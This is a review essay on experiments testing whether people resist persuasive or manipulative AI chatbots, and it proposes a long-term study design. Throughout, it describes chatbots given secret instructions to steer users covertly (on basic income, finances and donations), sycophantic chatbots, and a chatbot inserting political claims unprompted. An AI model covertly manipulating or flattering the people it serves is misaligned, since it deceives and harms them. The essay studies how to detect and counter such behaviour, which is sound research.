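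This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it then missed the test. The gap in the table may also have widened by chance, although trained pupils were clearly better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. And an incomplete prompt is much easier to spot than a chatbot that is trying to mislead.

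The pupils practised checking answers, whereas the Estonian students only read about it, which may explain the different results. But reading is sometimes enough. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

### Training people to resist persuasion

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lesson about AI also protects people from deliberate persuasion. In their 15-minute tutorial, people act as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that human raters would prefer. They also see how a model can learn to flatter or manipulate. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

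The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them by any means, and one helped them book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" hotels. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (95% confidence interval 4 to 65 per cent). If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37 per cent of trained people would be.

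Persuasion fell in all three settings, including the charity appeal, and the researchers acknowledge that the tutorial may build general resistance. They also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants promised more to the charity than untrained ones (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot designed only to get money ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and participants knew the payments were hypothetical.

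The other sign, that trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible, is harder to accept. The researchers interpret these ratings as recognition of an ethical recommendation, but their own analysis of the conversations found that this chatbot often used biased information and appeals to scarcity. The higher truthfulness ratings could equally mean that trained participants failed to notice these tactics.

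Trust in AI fell about as much after the tutorial as after the video, and neither trust nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted who gave in. Something else in the tutorial must have made the difference, perhaps the examples of manipulation.

### Pointing out the tactics as they happen

After a general lesson, users still have to work out which replies to doubt. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tests an interface that identifies such replies for them. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing their money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions.

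After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (7.9 to 16.3). The benefit was much larger than any of the short warnings produced, though this chatbot was also more blatantly harmful than the ones that argued about politics.

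People with the interface rated the chatbot 0.85 SD less ethical, but their intention to act on its advice was only 0.52 SD lower. Some may have still found the advice useful after deciding that the chatbot was dishonest. The interface may have failed to protect them, or they may have recognized sound advice, which even a manipulative adviser sometimes gives.

After the debriefing, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. On three of the four trust questions, it fell about as much with the interface as without it. On the fourth, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, people with the interface lost more confidence (by 0.32 SD). Most of the general loss of trust therefore seems to have come from meeting a manipulative chatbot and being told about it, rather than from the interface's tags.

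Every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot, so someone who rejected all of its advice would count as a complete success. The transcripts give some reason to think people were more selective than that. Participants with the interface disputed the substance of the advice in 28 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. But a direct test would need a group that used the interface with an honest chatbot.

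It would also need to include some false alarms. The tags in this experiment were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which no outside product could see. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately when labeling 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. An unreliable detector would put warnings on honest replies, and users might learn to reject good advice or ignore the tags.

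### A label that made false posts more believable

A badly designed notice can make users worse at telling true claims from false ones. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight short posts about food and health. GPT-4 had written all eight in the style of the social network Weibo, basing four on accurate information and four on debunked rumours. Some of the posts, chosen at random, carried a red label saying that AI had generated the content.

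The label made accurate posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. It made false posts more credible, and the published coefficients seem to imply a rise of about 0.7 points. Suspicion would have lowered both ratings, and discernment would have lowered only the rating for false posts, so the result fits neither.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a good explanation. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that they didn't, so if readers became less sure of both, their ratings would fall for the accurate posts and rise for the false ones.

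People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily when they saw the label. The label made false posts more credible, and on one of the two topics, negative attitudes weakened this effect but did not remove it. The finding that the label helped false posts and hurt accurate ones comes from only eight posts, and other studies have mostly found that AI labels lower the credibility of true and false content alike. It is still a good reason to test a label on both true and false content before making it compulsory.

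### Right answers without better judgement

Rani, Danry and colleagues tested whether people can learn discernment from an honest AI that explains which claims are false (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, 2026). At the start of the study and after two and four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

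The conversations raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from people becoming less suspicious and accepting more fake items as real. They recognised real news about as well as before.

Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the AI, but the study had no comparison group who judged news for four weeks without it. Participants saw only a few new items in each session, so some sets may have been harder, and tiredness or boredom could also have built up. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by less, and that fall could be chance (6.8 points, with an interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). If people had lost the ability to recognise fakes, they should have done clearly worse there too. The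 study is better evidence that the conversations didn't teach people to recognise fakes than that they made people worse at it.

How an AI explains itself may matter. People whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they received any help, while people whose AI gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These correlations can't show which came first, since people already good at the task may have different conversations with the AI.

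### What a fall in persuasion is worth

If true claims greatly outnumber false ones, a small loss of trust in true claims can cancel a large gain in protection against false ones. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, make this argument about news. In an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), they estimate that people in experiments accept about 60 per cent of true news and 30 per cent of fake news.

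Suppose 5 of every 100 stories someone reads are fake. She believes 57 of the 95 true stories and, on average, 1.5 of the fake ones. If a warning stopped her from believing any fake stories but also lowered her acceptance of true ones from 60 to 58.4 per cent, she would lose 1.5 false beliefs and about 1.5 true ones. She would then judge about as many stories correctly as before.

Many chatbot users may be in a similar position. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for a quiz, reports that they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6 per cent of cases, but followed an incorrect one in only about 4 per cent. If a chatbot is usually right, its users have many more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

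This arithmetic counts every mistake equally, but a false belief about a drug dose can do far more harm than ignorance of a true fact about whales. Taken at face value, the Estonian results mean that the lesson prevented 7.2 mistakes for every 100 wrong answers and caused 17.7 for every 100 right ones. If one answer in ten were wrong, the lesson would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A ratio that high is implausible for maths puzzles but quite possible for a stranger's request for money, because refusing does the user almost no harm.

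General suspicion is therefore a reasonable defence against a chatbot built to defraud people, but it works poorly with an assistant that is mostly accurate and occasionally slanted, because users may reject accurate information too. This happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the people who resisted ChatGPT were resisting corrections of their own mistakes. Orchinik and Rand found no detectable loss of trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test whether people kept accepting a chatbot's true claims. The ten-question quiz included both true and false claims, and the AI's lies seemed to lose influence faster than its truthful advice.

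## What happens over weeks of ordinary use

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers paid people to listen to an argument. Outside a study, a persuader has to find an audience and then keep it. Some researchers think these two difficulties limit AI's influence much more than any resistance users learn.

### Finding an audience

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the hard part is getting anyone's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow an idea from the political scientist John Zaller, that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The effect on a whole population is then

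share of people who receive the message × effect on those who do.

In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot changed opinions about as much as a campaigner's video or a political advertisement. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The obstacle is therefore finding people who want to discuss a subject like college tuition with a chatbot, not price. Campaigns can buy more television time, but they have no comparable way to find more of these people.

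Some campaigns tried AI persuasion anyway in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from 1.7 per cent. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, persuasion raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. If the campaign's conversations had worked equally well, it would have won over about 2 people for every 1,000 it texted.

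Tadepalli's other evidence from the election is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. But they might have done even worse without it, and this evidence covers only advertisements, even though they were made with AI.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also trusts the apparent lack of real-world impact more than the laboratory results, though with "moderate uncertainty". In one of Linch's examples, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts seem to have done better than about 98 per cent of human users. This result fits the exposure argument quite well, despite looking like a counterexample, because everyone who posts on that forum has asked for an argument.

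A company whose chatbot people use every day has an audience, but its users mostly talk to the chatbot about things other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. That share probably varies over the year, since *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that people seek more political information near elections, though they mostly want facts rather than recommendations.

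The chatbot could also raise the subject unprompted. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets soon reported it. On the exposure view, a company can avoid getting caught only by having its chatbot raise the subject rarely, and users who catch it can switch to a rival.

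### An assistant with a hidden opinion

Velez and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026. They built a chatbot with common features such as web search and voice, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,160 used the chatbot enough to enter the main experiment. Many imported a file of preferences from the AI they already used.

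For the first four weeks the researchers paid people to get used to the chatbot by planning trips or checking political claims with it. (The side test on social media took place in these weeks.) People's average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody with no conditions attached.
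- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The secret instructions let the chatbot bring up basic income only when the conversation was already about something like jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do so once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and had to leave the subject out if no natural opening came up. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday worries about money.

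| Outcome, compared with people who had no persuasion | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | +0.13 | +1.55 |
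| Belief that the chatbot was biased (SD) | +0.12 | +1.28 |

One open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert hints. The interval for the hints' effect starts almost at zero, so the data barely distinguish it from no effect. About 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40 per cent of the group who never saw the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see the message. After five weeks only a third of people had, so they added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics to the home page for all three groups. They estimate that reaching 60 per cent of people without these additions would have taken another eleven weeks.

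Even then, basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. There would be fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform and everyday money or work in another 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

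If covert persuasion was weak only because so few people encountered it, the people who did encounter it should have moved about as far as those who had the open conversation. Comparing them directly with everyone else would be misleading, since people who often talk to a chatbot about money may differ in other ways. Velez and colleagues instead used the random assignment. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions influenced opinions only through those conversations, then

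effect on people reached = average effect on the group ÷ extra share reached

= 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The unrounded figures give an estimate of 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. The estimate may be slightly too high, because some people saw the chatbot mention basic income without clearly arguing its side. If those mentions also moved opinions, the formula wrongly counts their effect as part of the effect on people who saw the chatbot clearly argue its side.

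The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective as the covert argument. Rarity explains only a factor of two. The other factor of five is the ratio of 0.36 SD to 0.068 SD, both measured among people who received some persuasion.

Most of that remaining difference probably comes from what people read. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot that argued openly. Someone asking how to cover next month's rent also isn't there to evaluate the welfare system, and can easily skip a remark about it. The models could persuade more strongly than this, since open conversations with the same two, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a separate trial.

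The results for supporters and opponents also suggest that the covert chatbot's small effect came more from how weakly it made its case than from users' resistance. It moved opponents of basic income by 0.057 SD and supporters by only 0.022. But supporters weren't harder to persuade in general, since the open conversation moved them further than it moved opponents (0.42 against 0.22 SD). With supporters, the covert chatbot found fewer openings to argue against basic income, and when it did argue against the policy, it often began by listing the benefits.

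Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it but might have read the covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening within 24 hours of the survey, Velez and colleagues found an average effect of 0.099 SD, nearly three times the overall figure. This is only weak evidence of forgetting, because the chatbot used only about 11 per cent of such openings, so most of these people had probably not just read the argument. They may differ from other users in some way, or the figure may be partly luck.

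The researchers also checked whether more exposure had a larger effect. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message had little effect even on people who received it.

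The test is too weak to support much of a conclusion. If an average of 1.2 conversations per person produced an effect of 0.034 SD, one more conversation would add about 0.03 SD. The margin of error on the comparison between the top and bottom thirds is roughly three times that, so the test would have missed an effect that grew steadily with each conversation.

The weekly surveys have the same limitation. Velez and colleagues asked everyone one question about basic income in each of seven weeks, and the estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD with no clear upward trend. The estimates would have risen if influence had accumulated over the eight weeks, or if the message had stayed equally persuasive while reaching more people. But each weekly estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, which is larger than the whole effect at the end. The results therefore rule out rapid growth,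 but they are too imprecise to distinguish a small effect that was slowly building from one that faded as quickly as the chatbot renewed it.

### What users noticed

Although the chatbot kept its hints short, people who used the secretly instructed version were slightly more likely than the control group to say it felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.113 SD in both cases, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

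These are averages over the whole group, so the reaction was probably stronger among people who read the arguments. Dividing by 0.51, as before, gives about 0.25 SD for the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade. That is still far below the 1.55 SD for the chatbot that argued openly.

Trust in the chatbot did not fall measurably. The difference was 0.026 SD in the chatbot's favour (interval −0.035 to 0.087), so a large loss of trust is very unlikely. People sent about 4 fewer messages each over the eight weeks, but the interval runs from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more, so it is not clear that they used it less.

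The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so even people who had stopped liking the chatbot had a reason to open it. The usage figures are therefore weak evidence of whether real customers would leave. Participants' answers about whether they would keep using it are better evidence, though people who say they will give up an app often don't.

Users may have learned to discount the chatbot's opinion, since they noticed that it had one and its effect stayed small. Nothing in the results contradicts this. Trust held steady, but Orchinik and Rand's warning also worked without a detectable fall in trust.

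But the experiment can't show this, because it didn't tell a randomly chosen group of users about the secret instructions and compare them with the rest. The people who noticed the bias may have been those who already disagreed most, or those whose chatbot mentioned basic income most clumsily. Weak hints would also have a small effect on people who suspected nothing. People also had little to learn from, since the average person in the group encountered only 1.2 arguments in total.

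The setting may also have made the bias easier to notice than it would be in ordinary life. Everyone had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive information. They answered a question about basic income every week, among questions on other policies, so a user whose chatbot also kept bringing up basic income had a strong hint that it was biased.

Velez and colleagues had planned to repeat the final survey four weeks later. They cancelled the repeat because the effect in the first survey was so small, so nobody knows how much of either effect would have lasted. The missing data matter more for the open conversation, because its effect of 0.36 SD could have shrunk considerably within a month.

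A covert campaign could still matter even if it barely changes each user's views, because a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. A determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of just adding a paragraph to its instructions. But outsiders could detect the campaign even if no user became suspicious. The persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for a change.

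### When familiarity builds trust

The rise in trust during the first four weeks counts against the expectation that long experience makes people warier. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, others had one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a control group had one with no information about them.

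With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot (by 0.15 points), rated it as more competent and more useful (0.14 points each) and reported being more willing to take its advice (0.08 points). Personalisation mostly didn't affect these trends. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, but the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire then partly caught up. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much puts people off until they get used to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember and had only received different instructions.

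In a test at the end, people chose among the chatbot's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Personalisation did not clearly make them accept more of the impossible ones, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they took the test only once, so it can't show whether five days of growing trust had made everyone less careful.

The upward trend may also be somewhat exaggerated. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who finished all five sessions, which excluded about 10 per cent of those who started. People who disliked the chatbot more each day would have had good reason to drop out. The chatbot also had no hidden aim, so there were no warning signs for users to miss. The study is evidence of how people respond to an adviser that seems helpful, but anyone deploying a misleading chatbot would also want it to seem helpful for the first few weeks. In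 the basic-income experiment, the covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 SD) than among those who had not (0.021 SD), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Flattery gives people more to notice, but they still don't seem to tire of it quickly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 Americans who had a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times in three weeks. The suggested dilemmas involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

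People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood from the start than people who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster. Most other reactions, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed level or declined slightly. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the flattering chatbot as to friends and family. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it narrowed the gap between the chatbot and friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Most of this shift appeared early and then persisted, so the study shows that the influence lasted for three weeks, but not that it kept growing.

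This matters because friends are one way people find out that a chatbot has been too kind to them. After the five-day study, people with the control and memory chatbots also felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. Neither result means people had stopped asking. In the flattery study, they spent as much time with others as before, though they reported enjoying it a little less (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

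A longer experiment found a limited kind of habituation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and partly because they found the cold ones more engaging.

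By contrast, people's sadness at the end of their conversations increased over the month, more steeply with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. The comparison may be too strong, because most of the increase came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Ratings of its helpfulness hardly changed, so people who had grown bored with its manner did not conclude that its advice was worse.

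The two studies found opposite trends in how understood people felt over time. The feeling grew in the flattery study, but in this one it declined by 1.7 points a week for every version of the chatbot. The studies used different models and topics. The chatbot in this study also confided in its users, while the one in the flattery study agreed with them, and people may tire of a chatbot's personality more easily than of its approval.

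### Whether people leave

Leaving a chatbot protects people only from influence they dislike. The users in the basic-income experiment liked their chatbot a little less when it had an agenda, and in an open market some of them might have switched. A company could avoid this by keeping its hints rare, but then it would persuade hardly anyone. For covert political argument, the exposure view therefore holds up fairly well, at least over eight weeks and with instructions this mild.

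The idea that users learn to resist AI influence is poorly supported for flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they tended to say that it understood them best.

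The chatbots were labelled only A, B and C, so these people didn't know they were choosing a flatterer. Some might have chosen differently if the researchers had told them which one it was. But many of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied recognised the flattery without being told, and some of them kept using their chatbot because of it.

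## What a long-running study would have to measure

Nobody seems to have followed people through months of using a misleading assistant, told a random half of them how it might behave, and checked whether its influence then faded. The ten-question quiz gave people a chance to learn but lasted only half an hour. The basic-income experiment ran for eight weeks, but its researchers never told a random group about the secret instructions. A long study that did tell a random group would need a few thousand people and most of a year. The hard part would be ruling out everything else that could make an assistant's influence shrink.

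### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Suppose a company measures how far its assistant moves users' opinions, and the effect falls from 10 points on a 100-point scale in week 1 to 4 points in week 26. This drop alone doesn't show that users have learned to resist. The table gives two invented histories that both end at 4 points, and in one of them nobody has learned anything.

| What changed between week 1 and week 26 | Nobody learns | Users learn |
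|---|---|---|
| Effect in week 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The most suspicious users quit | +3 | +3 |
| Forgetting | −1 | −1 |
| Habituation | −2 | −2 |
| Fatigue | −1 | −1 |
| Repeated questioning | −1 | −1 |
| An update to the model | −4 | 0 |
| Learned discounting | 0 | −4 |
| Effect in week 26 | 4 | 4 |

When suspicious users leave, the average effect rises. If a quarter of users move only 1 point and the rest move 13, the average is 10. Once that quarter has left, the average is 13, although no individual's response has changed.

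Forgetting would matter if the company surveyed people right after the conversation in week 1 but a few days after it in week 26. Fatigue means people are tired of the whole study, not just of this assistant's style, and click through it. Repeated questioning can keep people's answers from changing, because they remember what they said last time and want to be consistent. Developers also update their models, so the assistant may argue less well in week 26.

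These problems have come up in existing studies. Akbulut and colleagues could attribute people's growing warmth towards their chatbots to repetition rather than personalisation only because they included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say why people became worse at judging new headlines.

### Crossing the assistant with the disclosure

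Placebo researchers have a similar problem, since someone who feels better after taking a pill may be responding to the drug or to her belief that she has taken it. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes a design that separates the two. Some participants get the drug and others get a placebo, and within each group, researchers tell some people they are getting the drug and others they are getting the placebo. According to *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, researchers have traditionally used this design for everyday drugs such as caffeine, nicotine and alcohol.

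The same approach would work for an assistant. Half the participants would use a misleading assistant throughout the study, and half would use an honest one with the same name, style and answer length. On a few chosen topics, the misleading assistant would argue for one side with slanted or invented evidence, while the honest one would give accurate evidence for both sides. A random half of each group would then receive a disclosure, making four groups, or "cells".

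The placebo design involves lying to people in two of its four cells. A study of assistants can avoid this by using a notice that is true for everyone. For example, participants might be told that some assistants in the study have instructions to change users' opinions by leaving out or inventing evidence, and that theirs may be one of them. Because everyone reads the same notice, its wording can't explain a difference between users of the two kinds of assistant.

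But such a notice is weaker than a full disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested full disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw an "AI-generated" label, and only 6.3 points among those who also saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose.

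An honest assistant has no such instructions to quote, but the researchers could add a fifth group who use the misleading assistant and see its real instructions. This would show how much more protection full knowledge gives than a general warning. They should also do as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did and never send the chatbot's server information about which notice a person had seen, so that the chatbot can't adapt its arguments to the notice.

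The study should also randomize when each person reads the notice. If everybody read it in the same week, and a scandal about chatbots broke a few days later, the notice might appear to work on its own when it only worked in combination with the scandal. If people were instead randomly assigned to read it four, eight or twelve weeks after they start, the researchers could also see whether it works better on newcomers than on people who have grown fond of the assistant.

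The study would also assign a random date to people in the groups without disclosure, who would read a neutral notice that day, such as one about changing the text size. It would time follow-ups from that date so that it always compares people with the same amount of experience.

### A formula for learned discounting

The outcome for each person is how far her opinion moves towards the side that the misleading assistant argues for. The difference between the average for its users and the average for users of the honest assistant is the persuasive effect. Learned discounting is the change that disclosure makes to this effect:

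learned discounting = (misleading − honest, with disclosure) − (misleading − honest, without disclosure).

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Average movement (points out of 100) | Misleading assistant | Honest assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without disclosure | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| With disclosure | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Learned discounting is (6 − 1) − (12 − 2) = −5 points, so disclosure halved the persuasive effect, from 10 points to 5. Comparing only the two groups with the misleading assistant would give a reduction of 6 points. That overstates learned discounting by one point, because the notice also made users of the honest assistant slightly less willing to change their answers.

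The subtraction removes most rival explanations. People with and without the disclosure have used the same assistant for the same time, so habituation, fatigue and forgetting should affect both groups about equally. A software change should too, if everyone gets it on the same day. Velez and colleagues followed this rule when they added economic news to their platform midway through the basic-income experiment. Using a model the researchers can keep unchanged for the whole study would be safer still.

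Comparing users who receive the disclosure with users who don't only partly cancels out the effect of boredom. If boredom halves every persuasive effect, it also halves the difference that disclosure makes, so the researchers should report the proportion of the effect that disclosure removes as well as the number of points. Disclosure might also lead people to use the assistant less, which would give them less time to get bored with it.

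The formula can't separate better judgement from general suspicion. Each test should therefore include some surprising but true claims, which both assistants support with good evidence, to see whether people still accept them.

### Why the study needs scheduled test conversations

In the basic-income experiment, 40 per cent of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income. A study that relied on ordinary use would also include people who never encountered the persuasion, and disclosure could increase their number. A user who grows wary of the assistant may stop asking it about politics. A survey would then show that it had influenced her less, even if its arguments would still persuade her as easily as before.

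The researchers should pay all participants to discuss a set topic with the assistant about 1, 4, 12 and 26 weeks after their notice date. The first test would measure the notice's initial effect. Lessons about misinformation can remain effective for about a month, so the tests at 4 and 12 weeks cover the period when the protection would probably fade. Any resistance left at 26 weeks would have to come from something more durable than the memory of reading a notice, such as a habit of checking.

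The tests should vary both the topic and the assistant. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment that shows why. Rats learned a response that switched on a light at the front of their chamber, and over half an hour they made it less and less often. When the researchers moved the light to the rear, the rats responded more often than they had at the start. The earlier decline happened because they had lost interest in that particular light, not because they were tired.

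A "different assistant" could have a new name, voice and layout but the same instructions to mislead or to be honest. Comparing how much users resist each assistant would then help to identify why they resist.

| Where people resist | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only with the usual assistant, on old and new topics | They distrust that assistant, or are bored with it |
| With both assistants, on old and new topics | They recognise the tactic, or have become generally suspicious |
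| Only on topics they have discussed before | They remember the arguments or their own earlier answers |
| With both assistants, and also with an article by a human writer | They are tired of the study |

A couple of weeks without the assistant would help separate distrust from boredom in the first row. The new topics must also be unrelated to the old ones, because when chatbots in the experiments by Costello and colleagues promoted one conspiracy theory, people's belief in others rose too.

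On old topics, people should rate their opinion before and after the test conversation. The first rating shows how much of the earlier persuasion remains, and the change between the two ratings shows how well a new attempt works.

At each date, the researchers should also test newcomers, as in the bus-lane example, to see how much influence the assistant loses through users' experience alone.

The tests might teach people to be careful. Maertens and colleagues dealt with this in their 2025 experiment on climate misinformation by recruiting separate groups for each follow-up, so that nobody answered the final questions more than once. With four test dates, separate groups would quadruple the size of the study. A check that needs fewer participants would be to leave a random fifth of them untested until week 26 and see whether their answers differ from everyone else's.

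### What to record

Belief is the easiest outcome to measure, but one question is rarely enough, because random variation in people's answers can hide a real change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged answers to three questions on each policy, as Velez and colleagues did for basic income.

Participants' choices should have real consequences, as they did for the e-book shoppers. A long study could also let participants pick a different product after the disclosure, to measure how much of the steering the disclosure reverses.

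To measure detection, the researchers should ask users which side the assistant favours and compare their answers with its instructions. They also need to ask the honest assistant's users, because people report things that never happened. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5 per cent of the people who saw no AI label later said they had seen one. If 40 per cent of the misleading assistant's users say it was biased, and 25 per cent of the honest assistant's users say the same, only about 15 percentage points reflect real detection.

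The study should ask separately about trust in the assistant being studied and trust in AI in general. Trust is also a poor guide to whether people are safe. After GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory without its safeguards, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points when it argued against one.

Continued use means little while researchers are paying for it, as they did in the basic-income experiment. The last month of the study could be unpaid, with participants free to use their usual assistant, a rival or neither. Some evidence suggests that an openly persuasive assistant would lose users. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to messages that their covert chatbot had already answered, then scored both sets with a model that predicts which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. But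 the scores only predict preference, and the comparison did not measure whether users would leave.

Measuring five outcomes at four dates gives twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent level one of them would be expected to look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore name a main outcome in advance. A sensible choice would be belief on a new topic, with the usual assistant, at 12 weeks.

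### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is real (80 per cent "power") and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out the standard calculation for two groups. Learned discounting compares four averages, each with its own random error. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the variance of such a comparison is the sum of each cell's variance divided by its number of people. One small cell can therefore spoil a large study. With equal cells and outcomes in SDs,

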